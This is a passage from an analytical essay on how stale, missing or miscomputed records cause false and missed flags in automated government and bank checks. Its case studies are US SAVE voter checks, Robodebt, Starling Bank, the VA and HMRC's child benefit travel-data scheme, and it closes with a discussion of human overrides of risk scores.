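| Stale record | The file still shows a job the tenant has left | The file doesn't yet show a new job | Depends on which way people's circumstances change |
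| Wrong person | A stranger's wages appear on a tenant's claim | The stranger's own claim shows no wages | Both, often in pairs |
| Altered value | An average puts earnings in months without work | An average dilutes a short, well-paid job | Both |
| Wrong measure | Wages include a one-off payment | Taxable wages leave out tax-free income | False flags if the record covers too much, misses if it covers too little |

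False flags are much easier to discover than misses, because the people wrongly flagged complain. An office that learns about errors in its data mainly from complaints will therefore think that those errors cause only false flags.

### The missing return flight

Suppose a benefit office has 100,000 claimants and wants to find those who have emigrated. Its rule flags anyone with a recorded departure and no recorded return. In the past year, 1,000 claimants emigrated and 20,000 took a short trip and came home. Every departure is on file, so the rule flags all 1,000 emigrants, and if every return were on file too, it would flag nobody else.

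Some return journeys, however, are missing from the file, perhaps because a ferry company sent no passenger list or a clerk misspelled a name. Those travellers then appear to have emigrated.

| Returns missing from the file | False flags | True flags | Precision | Share of all harmless claimants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 1,000 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 2% |

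In the middle row, the file contains 95% of all returns, which many offices would call good data, but half the flags are wrong. The missing 5% leads to false flags on 1,000 of the 20,000 travellers who came home, and the office is looking for only 1,000 emigrants. Each extra percentage point of missing returns adds 200 false flags.

The damage from missing departures is less visible. If 5% of departures are also missing, the rule misses 50 emigrants and no longer flags 50 of the 1,000 returned travellers it would have flagged by mistake, so precision stays at 50%.

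The example assumes one trip per claimant. Someone who takes four trips has four chances of a missing return record, and at 5% each the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all 20,000 claimants travelled that often, a rule that flagged any unmatched departure would produce about 3,700 false flags. The office could reduce this to about 1,000 by checking only each person's latest movement. Clustered gaps would still cause false flags. If one ferry company never sends its passenger lists, everyone who regularly comes home on its boats gets flagged, however often the office reruns the check. Missing return records were a large-scale problem when the United Kingdom used travel records to check child benefit claims.

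### Stale citizenship records on US voter rolls

A check of US voter rolls has shown how stale records produce wrong flags when the target is rare. The check uses the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system, which began 40 years ago to verify whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. Officials used to need a person's immigration number to search SAVE, and voter registration forms don't ask for one. In 2025, the Trump administration linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

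A February 2026 investigation by The Texas Tribune and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica describes how the new search works. SAVE first reads the citizenship entry in the Social Security file. If that entry shows a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases, but it can't always find the person. Some of the best citizenship data are in DHS's own files, and searching those requires an immigration number, which the voter form lacks. If the second search fails, the system can be left with an out-of-date Social Security entry.

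Immigrants often get a Social Security number long before they become citizens. The Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to come in and report the change, according to Putterman (2026), who examined the tool for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Far more people gain citizenship than give it up, so nearly all the outdated entries make a citizen look like a noncitizen.

Records can also be matched to the wrong person, because many states hold only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number. Kathleen Romig, a former Social Security official, told ProPublica that a citizen named Jane Smith could lose her vote because of a noncitizen with the same name.

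In Missouri, state officials used SAVE to check about 6,000 voters whose citizenship they already had reason to doubt. They told counties to suspend the voters it flagged while the state verified the results. The second of the 74 names sent to Boone County was a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony. About two months later, in January 2026, the state sent out revised lists. Boone County's fell to 33 names and St. Louis County's fell from 691 to 133. When Missouri asked why one voter had changed from noncitizen to citizen between searches, a USCIS official replied that DHS had gained access to passport data in the meantime.

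Texas ran all 18 million of its registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724. The state sent the names to the counties, and many counties gave voters 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed those who didn't answer. In Denton County, 12 of 84 flagged voters proved their citizenship. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. The other 58 cases remained open, so the share of wrong flags in Denton was between 14% and 83%. Reports conflict on how many of Travis County's 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to a state agency. The Tribune reports 11 (11%), while The Washington Times (2026), citing a county filing, reports 65 (67%).

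The number of known errors grew as officials investigated further. In the Tribune and ProPublica's survey of 97 Texas counties, just over 5% of flagged voters had proved to be citizens. By September 2026, the state had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters, or 21%, were citizens, according to KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). SAVE had flagged 506 of them because it didn't yet have their passport data when Texas ran its check. The state referred another 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting. Nobody has published a result for the remaining 2,029, so the published results show only that at most 79% of the flags were right.

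Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, concedes that the system can't always find the latest citizenship record for someone born abroad. He argues that SAVE is only a tool, and that the state must decide what to do when it can't verify a voter's citizenship. USCIS told PolitiFact that its staff manually check flags on people who say they are citizens before returning results to the states. States must also take further steps to verify a result under the agreements ProPublica reviewed and, if those steps fail, contact the voter.

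This would be a good defence if states had treated the results as leads, but Missouri suspended voters first and checked afterwards. In Texas, hundreds of the flagged voters had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which asks for proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported such cases in December, but the state didn't compare its list with those files until 2026. USCIS also bears some responsibility for deploying the tool before it had the passport data. One of its officials said on a recorded call that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

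The system also returns many inconclusive results. By late August 2025, it had identified 96.3% of the voters it checked as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens, according to a document reviewed by ProPublica. For another 3.1%, roughly 80 times as many as the noncitizens, it couldn't find the person or needed more information. Utah shows what can happen to such people. In January 2026, the state's lieutenant governor said officials had found one confirmed noncitizen among 2 million registered voters, as Putterman reports. But the state also couldn't verify the citizenship of over 5,000 others, many of them older people who had needed no documents when they registered, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: New Hurdles to Having Votes Counted* (2026). In October, the state mailed ballots listing only federal races to more than 4,000 of them who hadn't answered its letters.

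### The courts and the position now

In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the expanded SAVE. She found that DHS had broken the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, among other laws, by pooling and disclosing the data. The Texas Tribune reports that another judge soon ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio because of an earlier settlement.

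In late September, the Supreme Court voted six to three to lift the block while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election, but it allows inquiries into individuals, which the majority said the block was preventing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, objected that the majority hadn't considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. States may use the tool for now, although no court has found its flags accurate.

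The Justice Department had also been collecting state voter files to run through SAVE. Judge Sooknanan ruled in October that this was unlawful, according to Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Finally Invalidates DOJ’s Nationwide Voter Roll Crusade*. The department still went to court over a list of 20,930 "likely non-citizens" whose ballots it wanted California not to count. Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026) reports that, in an analysis filed with the court, 42% of the names examined were not on the state's current voter files. The department moved to drop the case in November, about a week before a court-appointed expert was due to examine the list's accuracy, according to CBS News' *DOJ moves to drop its lawsuit*. The Supreme Court scheduled a hearing for 8 December 2026 on whether Arizona may remove suspected noncitizens within the 90-day period, a case that Latina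 Lista's *The Supreme Court Case That Could Do What the SAVE Act Couldn’t* (2026) describes.

### Why 98% accuracy doesn't mean that 98% of flags are right

In spring 2026, USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy had been 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before. It also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports wider checks, told The Washington Times that 98% was pretty good for a government programme.

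The 98% is the share of manual checks that employees got right. The newspaper describes the errors as people wrongly identified as noncitizens. Suppose employees check 10,000 people and make 200 mistakes, all of that kind. Precision again depends on the base rate, here the share of the 10,000 who really are noncitizens.

| Noncitizens among 10,000 people checked | True flags | False flags | Accuracy of checks | Precision of flags |
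|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 98% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 98% | 83% |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 98% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 98% | 20% |

The numbers in the table are invented, but the agency could report 98% accuracy under any row. We could tell which row is closest to the truth only if USCIS published how many people its staff checked and how many turned out to be noncitizens. The groups suing over SAVE told the Supreme Court that the government hasn't released an error rate for the voter checks.

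Critics can also misuse the figure by applying it to all voters. SAVE's error rate over all voters must be far lower than 2%, because that rate would have produced 1.3 million false flags, and the government says SAVE has flagged 28,635 people out of more than 65 million. In Texas, the 578 known mistakes amount to about one registered voter in 31,000 but make up 21% of the flags.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

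Accurate and current records can still produce a wrong flag if the software uses them in the wrong calculation. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department paid benefits each fortnight and reduced them according to what the person had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held annual earnings figures. Software compared the two sets of figures, and the department asked people to explain any difference. If someone didn't supply payslips, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the period the employer had listed, often the whole year, and treated the average as the person's actual fortnightly income.

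Take a woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefit. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and correctly reported zero in each of the other 13. The average is

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

To simplify the Australian rules, suppose that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced it by 0.5 × A$900, or A$450. The department would therefore conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings by A$1,000 in every fortnight that she worked, but she was claiming no benefit then, so the understatement does not reduce the supposed debt.

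The same calculation can also miss a real debt. Suppose a man is on benefit all year and conceals a job that paid him A$1,300 in each of two fortnights. Under the simplified rules, he was entitled to no benefit in those fortnights and owes A$1,000. But his average income over the year is A$2,600 / 26, or A$100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce his benefit, so the calculated debt is zero.

In the woman's case, both databases were correct, so checking them for missing or stale entries would not have helped. The mistake was treating an annual total as evidence of earnings in a particular fortnight, which works only if earnings are steady. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings, which is often why they claim. Before Robodebt, staff generally asked employers for payslips before raising a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to get this evidence themselves, and might have to trace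 a café job from years earlier.

In November 2019, the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt calculated this way invalid in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In a 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

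### When missing data produce silence

When missing data prevent a flag, nobody complains, and an office can go for years without noticing.

British banks must check their customers against the government's list of people and firms under financial sanctions. In January 2023, Starling Bank discovered that its automated system had been checking customers against only a fraction of that list since 2017, according to a 2024 notice from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Over the same years, the bank grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. It has since reported several potential sanctions breaches. The regulator fined it nearly £29 million, partly for the screening failure and partly for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

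Routine performance figures could easily have failed to show the problem. Suppose a list has 4,000 names and a bank loads only 400 of them, chosen at random. The bank will catch about a tenth of the sanctioned customers it should. False matches will also fall by about nine-tenths, because innocent customers are compared with fewer names. Precision will hardly change, so analysts will have a short queue with the usual mix of true and false matches, which a manager could take as a sign that the system works well.

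There is also a dispute over whether software is leaving out evidence at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays compensation for injuries and illnesses connected with military service. In December 2021, the VA introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also determines whether the file is ready for a human rater or needs another medical examination first. If the tool misses a line in the records, the rater may see nothing that supports the claim.

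KSL carried an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, which found that the VA's count of errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026. The share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back for more evidence or reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%. The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, says there is "no evidence" that the tool causes errors. He says the count rose because the number of denials that veterans appealed through this kind of review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

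Slaven's explanation accounts for much of the rise in the number of errors. If reviews quadrupled and nothing else changed, 66,000 errors would become about 264,000. But more reviews alone wouldn't raise the share that reviewers send back, and he didn't address that figure when the reporters asked him about it.

The rising share doesn't show that the tool is to blame. The VA expanded the tool over the same five years, but Congress also widened eligibility for illnesses linked to toxic exposure in 2022, which changed the mix of claims, and lawyers may have become better at picking decisions to appeal. The VA's statistics don't separate automated mistakes from human ones, and they include an error only if the veteran appeals. A VA official told Congress that accuracy was close to 94%, but that figure comes from a sample of approvals as well as denials, so it doesn't contradict a 35% send-back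 rate.

There is better evidence that the tool sometimes fails than that it caused the increase. In a 2025 appeal over asthma, the review board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses evidence. The VA could use its own records to establish fairly well whether the tool caused the increase. Because it introduced the tool office by office and condition by condition, it could compare how often reviewers sent back claims for the same condition before and after an office got the tool, and at offices that didn't yet have it. It would be wise to do this soon, because the VA plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

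### Checking the inputs

A coverage test finds missing records by comparing the data received with the data expected. For a sanctions list, this can be as simple as comparing the number of names in the bank's copy with the number in the official list. Staff can also create a test customer with a sanctioned person's name and check whether an alert appears. Either test could have revealed Starling's gap within days.

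The benefit office has no official total to compare with, but it can look for implausible results. With 5% of returns missing, its file shows 2,000 of 21,000 travellers never coming back, nearly one in ten. If the office normally loses about 1,000 claimants a year to emigration, it should first suspect an error in the data. To estimate the share of returns that are missing, it could look for the return flights of 300 people known to have come home, perhaps because they later attended an appointment. If 15 are missing, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 8%. Precision could then be anywhere from about 38% to 63%. The estimate will be too low if people who attend appointments tend to travel through airports with good records.

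An age limit stops old records from triggering a flag until someone has refreshed them. It works only if the file shows when someone last confirmed an entry, rather than when someone copied it into the system. It also turns old records into unresolved cases, and Utah's federal-only ballots are a warning about what an office may do with those. A limit that is too strict causes misses, because some old records are still correct.

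Using a second source can remove many false flags. If two travel files each lack 5% of returns, and the gaps are independent, only 0.25% of returns will be missing from both. The 20,000 returned travellers would then produce 50 false flags instead of 1,000, and precision would rise from 50% to 95%. If both files get their data from the same airlines, however, the second may add nothing. A second source can also contain errors. In a letter to USCIS, the Texas secretary of state mentioned cases in which state driving-licence records had a person's citizenship wrong. In Arizona, a motor-vehicle database error led the state to think it had proof of citizenship from about 218,000 voters who had never provided it, according to Latina Lista.

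The second source may also correct mistakes in only one direction. A passport shows that a voter is a citizen, but many citizens don't have one, so a missing passport record proves little. Each added database also puts more personal information in one place, which was the main legal objection to SAVE.

To find altered values, an office can recompute a sample of inputs from the original documents and compare them with what the live system used. The check has to cover the live system because a formula that works in testing can still receive the wrong field in use. Faulty inputs have also produced miscalculated child-protection scores in a tool that staff were already using. If the Australian department had recalculated 100 of Robodebt's averaged debts from payslips, it would have found the problem quickly. Dividing each annual total by 26 again would not have revealed it, because repeating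 the software's own calculation only shows whether it did the intended sum.

A reviewer who traces a sample of cases by hand can also catch wrong joins by checking a second identifier, such as an address. None of these checks helps much with a record that measures the wrong thing. Jansen's payroll entry was complete, recent, correctly matched and correctly calculated, and a second payroll file would have contained the same €2,900.

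## The United Kingdom's use of travel records to check child benefit claims

In 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for more than 14,000 families whom it later accepted were entitled to it. It had used travel records to look for parents who had emigrated, and had stopped checking payroll records before suspending payments. Payroll records can help to show whether a parent still lives in the country, although they couldn't settle whether Jansen was overpaid. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, is a rare record of the data, the rule, the human checks and the outcomes together.

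### The rule and the travel data

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at a cost of £13.3 billion in 2024–25. A family now gets £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must normally live in the UK and should tell HMRC if they move abroad. But HMRC doesn't ask them to reconfirm a claim until the child turns 16, so it can go on paying a family for years after they have emigrated.

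To find such families, HMRC sends claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and national insurance numbers to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office compares them with its travel records and sends back the details of those who appear to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

The travel records come mainly from passenger details that airlines must submit before a flight, so they show who intended to travel. If a child falls ill and the family cancels on the morning of the flight, the file may still contain a departure. Border control data on people leaving could have corrected this, but the UK doesn't collect it. The UK does collect data on arrivals, but doesn't hold it on the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing. In 2024 and 2025, the match also covered only flights, so a mother who flew to Lyon and came home by train through the Channel Tunnel would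 have appeared to still be in France.

The Home Office told HMRC that these records could not establish where someone lives and were only a starting point for enquiries.

### The 2024 pilot

HMRC got access to the records under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot. Between March and December 2024, it tested the rule on a random sample of claimants.

| Step in the pilot | Claimants |
|---|---|
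| Sampled | 200,000 |
| Apparently absent for 12 weeks or more | 4,262 |
| Removed by simple checks (for example, the claimant had died or worked abroad for the Crown) | 79 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 |
| Found eligible | 1,411 |

For the payroll check, experienced staff looked for evidence that the claimant had kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This took judgement, because a payment might be a pension, an employer might be international, and a company director can be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. The check removed 12% of the matches. It couldn't clear self-employed people or parents without a job, because they have no payroll record.

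HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. The 61% figure overstates the accuracy of the travel match, because the payroll check had already removed some of the wrong flags. Across all 4,183 matches that staff investigated, 54% of claimants were ineligible.

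Because the sample was random, the pilot also shows how rare ineligible claimants were. They made up at least 1.1% of claimants, and the rule wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest, so about half the flags were wrong. HMRC made enquiries only about flagged claimants, so it doesn't know how many emigrants the rule missed.

The National Audit Office estimates that the pilot prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports a slightly higher official figure from earlier, £17 million, with 2,600 people removed from child benefit by a team of 15 investigators. HMRC projected that a full scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent, while the Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least £3.

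### What changed in 2025

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff made two changes to the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. Those at the workshop judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after HMRC had suspended the payments.

The workshop also agreed a longer form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Some people who move there keep their child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had over 70 questions and ran to 14 pages, up from six. Nobody had tested it on claimants before it went to all such travellers, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes that these travellers were the majority.

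The match also changed, because the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

Checking travel records over a longer period increases the chance that a claimant has a missing return, as frequent travel does. If a family goes abroad once a year and 5% of returns are missing, the chance of at least one gap rises from 5% over 12 months to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) over five years, even though the records are no worse. Whether a gap leads to a flag depends on the next travel record. If the family flies out again a month later, the software could infer that they had come home. If they travel only once a year, there is no such evidence until the next year's trip, so a single missing return can look like a very long absence.

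A longer look-back also finds more emigrants. Someone who left three years ago and hasn't flown since appears in a five-year search but not in a 12-month one. The effect on precision therefore depends on whether true or false flags increase faster. HMRC said it hadn't spotted the change because the share of claimants matched was much the same as in the pilot. That suggests the real effect was smaller than in the example, or that something else kept the number of matches down. But the longer period did make HMRC more likely to wrongly question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

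### Results of the first rollout

HMRC began by opening a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025, then sharply increased the number in mid-September. Claimants had a month to reply, so HMRC opened thousands of new cases before it could know how the earlier ones would end. Calls from claimants had made the problem clear by mid-October, but HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, and stopped only at the end of the month. By then it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

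It then trained the new staff in a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let claimants confirm by phone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK. To compare the outcomes with the pilot's on the same basis, the National Audit Office counts everyone the payroll check cleared at any stage.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
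| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check explains why so many working parents lost their payments, but not why the ineligible share fell from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared. HMRC says the share fell because phone confirmation let more people through, and the auditors agree that it probably lowered the standard of evidence. But if that were the whole reason, more than one in four of the people HMRC cleared (about 3,800 of 14,156) would have been ineligible, which seems too many. The longer look-back probably contributed as well, although HMRC has not published an estimate of its effect.

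Flags were least reliable in Northern Ireland. People there can fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the border without being recorded. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry were eligible (Marks, 2026), so 90% of those flags were wrong. The group is too small to account for the overall result, since leaving it out raises the ineligible share by only one percentage point.

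### Why the press counts were higher

News reports gave different numbers for the families wrongly affected. In January 2026, GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* put the share at 71% and reported that HMRC had confirmed only about 5% of cases, or 1,109, as non-compliant. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gave a figure of more than 17,000 families. In June 2026, Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* described all 23,000 suspensions as wrong, including those of families who had in fact emigrated. The National Audit Office's press release gave too low a figure. Its "over 8000" eligible claimants appear to be the 8,829 cleared after an enquiry, without the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended.

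The 71% is 17,000 reinstated claimants divided by all 23,794 cases, 5,600 of which were still open at that point. Marks said that the claimants in the open cases had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country (Civil Service World, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). The 5% would therefore rise as HMRC closed those cases.

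The January count also contained errors. In February, a minister told Parliament that HMRC was checking the quality of its data (Parallel Parliament, *Child Benefit*, 2026). In September, Marks gave revised figures for each month.

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
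| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The revised January figures include about 18,100 closed cases, the same total as the original count, but 5,000 of them are ineligible instead of 1,109, so HMRC seems to have reclassified nearly 4,000 cases from eligible to ineligible. The press had reported HMRC's own early figures, which were wrong.

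Early results would have been misleading even without that mistake, because HMRC can clear a parent with a UK job in minutes but has to wait for a reply from a family that may be abroad. In November, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, and a manager who judged the rule on those cases would have scrapped it.

Many of the later findings of ineligibility were probably made because claimants did not respond. Between January and February, the number of open cases fell by 5,200 and the number of ineligible claimants rose by 4,600, and Marks had said that the people with open cases were not responding. A lack of response is weak evidence, as the archived tax refunds in the United States showed. It is probably stronger evidence here, because a family still in the UK whose benefit stops has a good reason to respond and could settle the matter by phone. But some of these findings were wrong. Claimants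 can ask HMRC to reconsider, and the ineligible total fell by about 300 between March and July. Marks expects that the remaining requests could lower the ineligible share by about one more percentage point.

### What the suspensions saved and cost

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year, based on more than twice as many ineligible claims as were found. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims. A family with two children gets about £2,340 a year, so the estimate must include several years of payments per claim.

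Stopping payments before claimants replied added very little to that total. A month's benefit for two children is about £195, so if every ineligible family had two children, giving a month's notice would have cost HMRC about £1.8 million, or 3% of the saving. HMRC could have tried to recover some of that money later.

HMRC stopped payments to over 14,000 eligible families. It backdated the money, but some families told reporters of the shock of losing income and of having to hand over medical records and many bank statements. HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden". It couldn't tell the auditors how long these families waited on average. According to Marks's table, about 1,600 of them were still waiting for confirmation at the end of December.

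The complaints and compensation figures that HMRC cites are poor evidence that little harm was done. The complaints figure, which HMRC says stayed low, covers all its child benefit compliance work. HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, by April 2026, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify. HMRC also received more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout, nearly one for every enquiry.

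### Whether the data or the management was at fault

The National Audit Office considers the travel data a useful and innovative source and blames the way HMRC managed the rollout. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. Staff at a workshop dropped the most important safeguard without a formal risk assessment, and HMRC's customer service specialists did not help design the letters. HMRC also didn't tell the government board that had approved the data sharing about this change, and the board says it would expect to hear about major changes. The auditors want HMRC to keep trying new methods but control the risks better.

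Critics put more of the blame on the data. The Detail calls the travel records flawed and points to airline bookings that nobody used. On this view, a list of intended journeys is unsuitable for deciding who has emigrated, however well HMRC manages the process.

The auditors didn't test the quality or completeness of the travel data, so they can't rebut the criticism directly. They rely on the outcomes, which support using the data to choose whom to ask. In the pilot, 54% of flagged claimants were ineligible, compared with perhaps 1% or 2% of claimants overall. But the critics are right that the data could not justify stopping a family's money. HMRC says that it used no automated decision-making and that a member of staff made each decision to suspend. Without the payroll check, however, that person had little evidence except the travel match and could seldom have known which flags to reject.

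### The restart in March 2026

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It checks payroll records first and includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys when it matches travel records. It leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the claimant's absence. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything and another month before it decides. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four and can submit the evidence online.

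By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and it has since made the scheme part of its normal work. Almost half of the 650 were ineligible, which Marks contrasts with 39% in the first rollout. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first rollout included people whom the payroll check now removes before an enquiry opens. Without those 5,327 payroll cases, the first rollout had 18,467 cases, of which 9,010, or 49%, were ineligible. On that comparison, the new enquiries are no more accurate. The final share may be higher, since HMRC closed mostly eligible cases early on last time. HMRC clearly treats eligible families better now, since fewer of them face an enquiry and those who do can keep their benefit while they answer.

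Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to search a longer period of travel. It promises to exclude absences from before the claim began and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same absence. Neither safeguard would prevent a flag when the record of someone's return from an old holiday is missing. Checking only the latest journey, as the benefit office could, would avoid many of these flags, but HMRC would then miss people who had been paid during a long absence and had since come home.

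## Whether human overrides correct wrong scores

In 2025, HMRC's staff were free to reject a travel match, but without the payroll check they had little information to judge it by. A human reviewer improves the results only by departing from the system's output when it is wrong and keeping it when it is right. Researchers have measured how well people do this in a few settings, and their findings differ considerably, partly because "override" covers several different acts.

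### Direction, cost and ground

An override can lower the assessed risk, as when the caseworker dropped the flag on Jansen, or raise it, as when she opens the file of a tenant the rule had cleared. She can raise it only if she sees unflagged cases. ETIAS will issue most authorisations without human involvement, so its officials will mainly be able to correct false flags. In a bail court or on a child-protection hotline, a person decides every case, and overrides both raise and lower the assessed risk.

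Overriding a score also places a burden on the reviewer. In some offices she only has to click "reject", while others require a written reason or a supervisor's approval. The burden often applies in one direction only, which pushes decisions the other way. Even a recommendation alone can have this effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the predictions themselves had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably a judge who releases someone against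 advice expects more blame if it goes wrong.

The reason for an override matters most. The caseworker dropped Jansen's flag because of his back pay, which was missing from the system's data. If she had dropped it because a 32% wage gap didn't seem very suspicious to her, she would have been weighing the same facts as the rule, only differently, and she would have needed some reason to think she was better at it.

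### Broken legs

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a formula because of new facts in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one will keep him from going.

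Paul Meehl accepted that a decisive fact can justify overriding a formula, such as a broken leg when the formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but he did not think this justified much overriding. Almost every case has some unusual detail, and few details are as decisive as a broken leg. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that clinicians who may depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

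A reviewer can therefore catch every real exception and still make the results worse. Suppose a score makes a yes/no call in 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. Of the 200 wrong calls, 20 involve a real exception, and the reviewer reverses all 20. She also reverses 100 other calls because of details that seemed special to her but had no bearing on the outcome. The score was right in 80 of those. She has corrected 40 wrong calls and spoiled 80 right ones, leaving 760 right instead of 800.

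If both kinds of error are equally bad, reversing a group of calls helps only when more than half of them were wrong. If one kind is worse, the cut-off from the first section applies. A reviewer should drop a group of flags only if the share of bad cases among them is below the cut-off, and should flag a group of unflagged cases only if the share is above it. With the 10% cut-off used there, a caseworker does more harm than good if 15% of the flags she drops were for real overpayments, even though she is right about the other 85%.

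### The Allegheny County hotline

A computer fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how experienced staff worked with wrong scores. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. Since August 2016, they have had help from software that uses records of earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimates the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a new report. Workers see a single score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gives any child in the report.

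If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label. A worker can still screen the report out, but needs a supervisor's approval. Investigating a low-scoring family doesn't require that approval, so a low score is easier to override than a high one.

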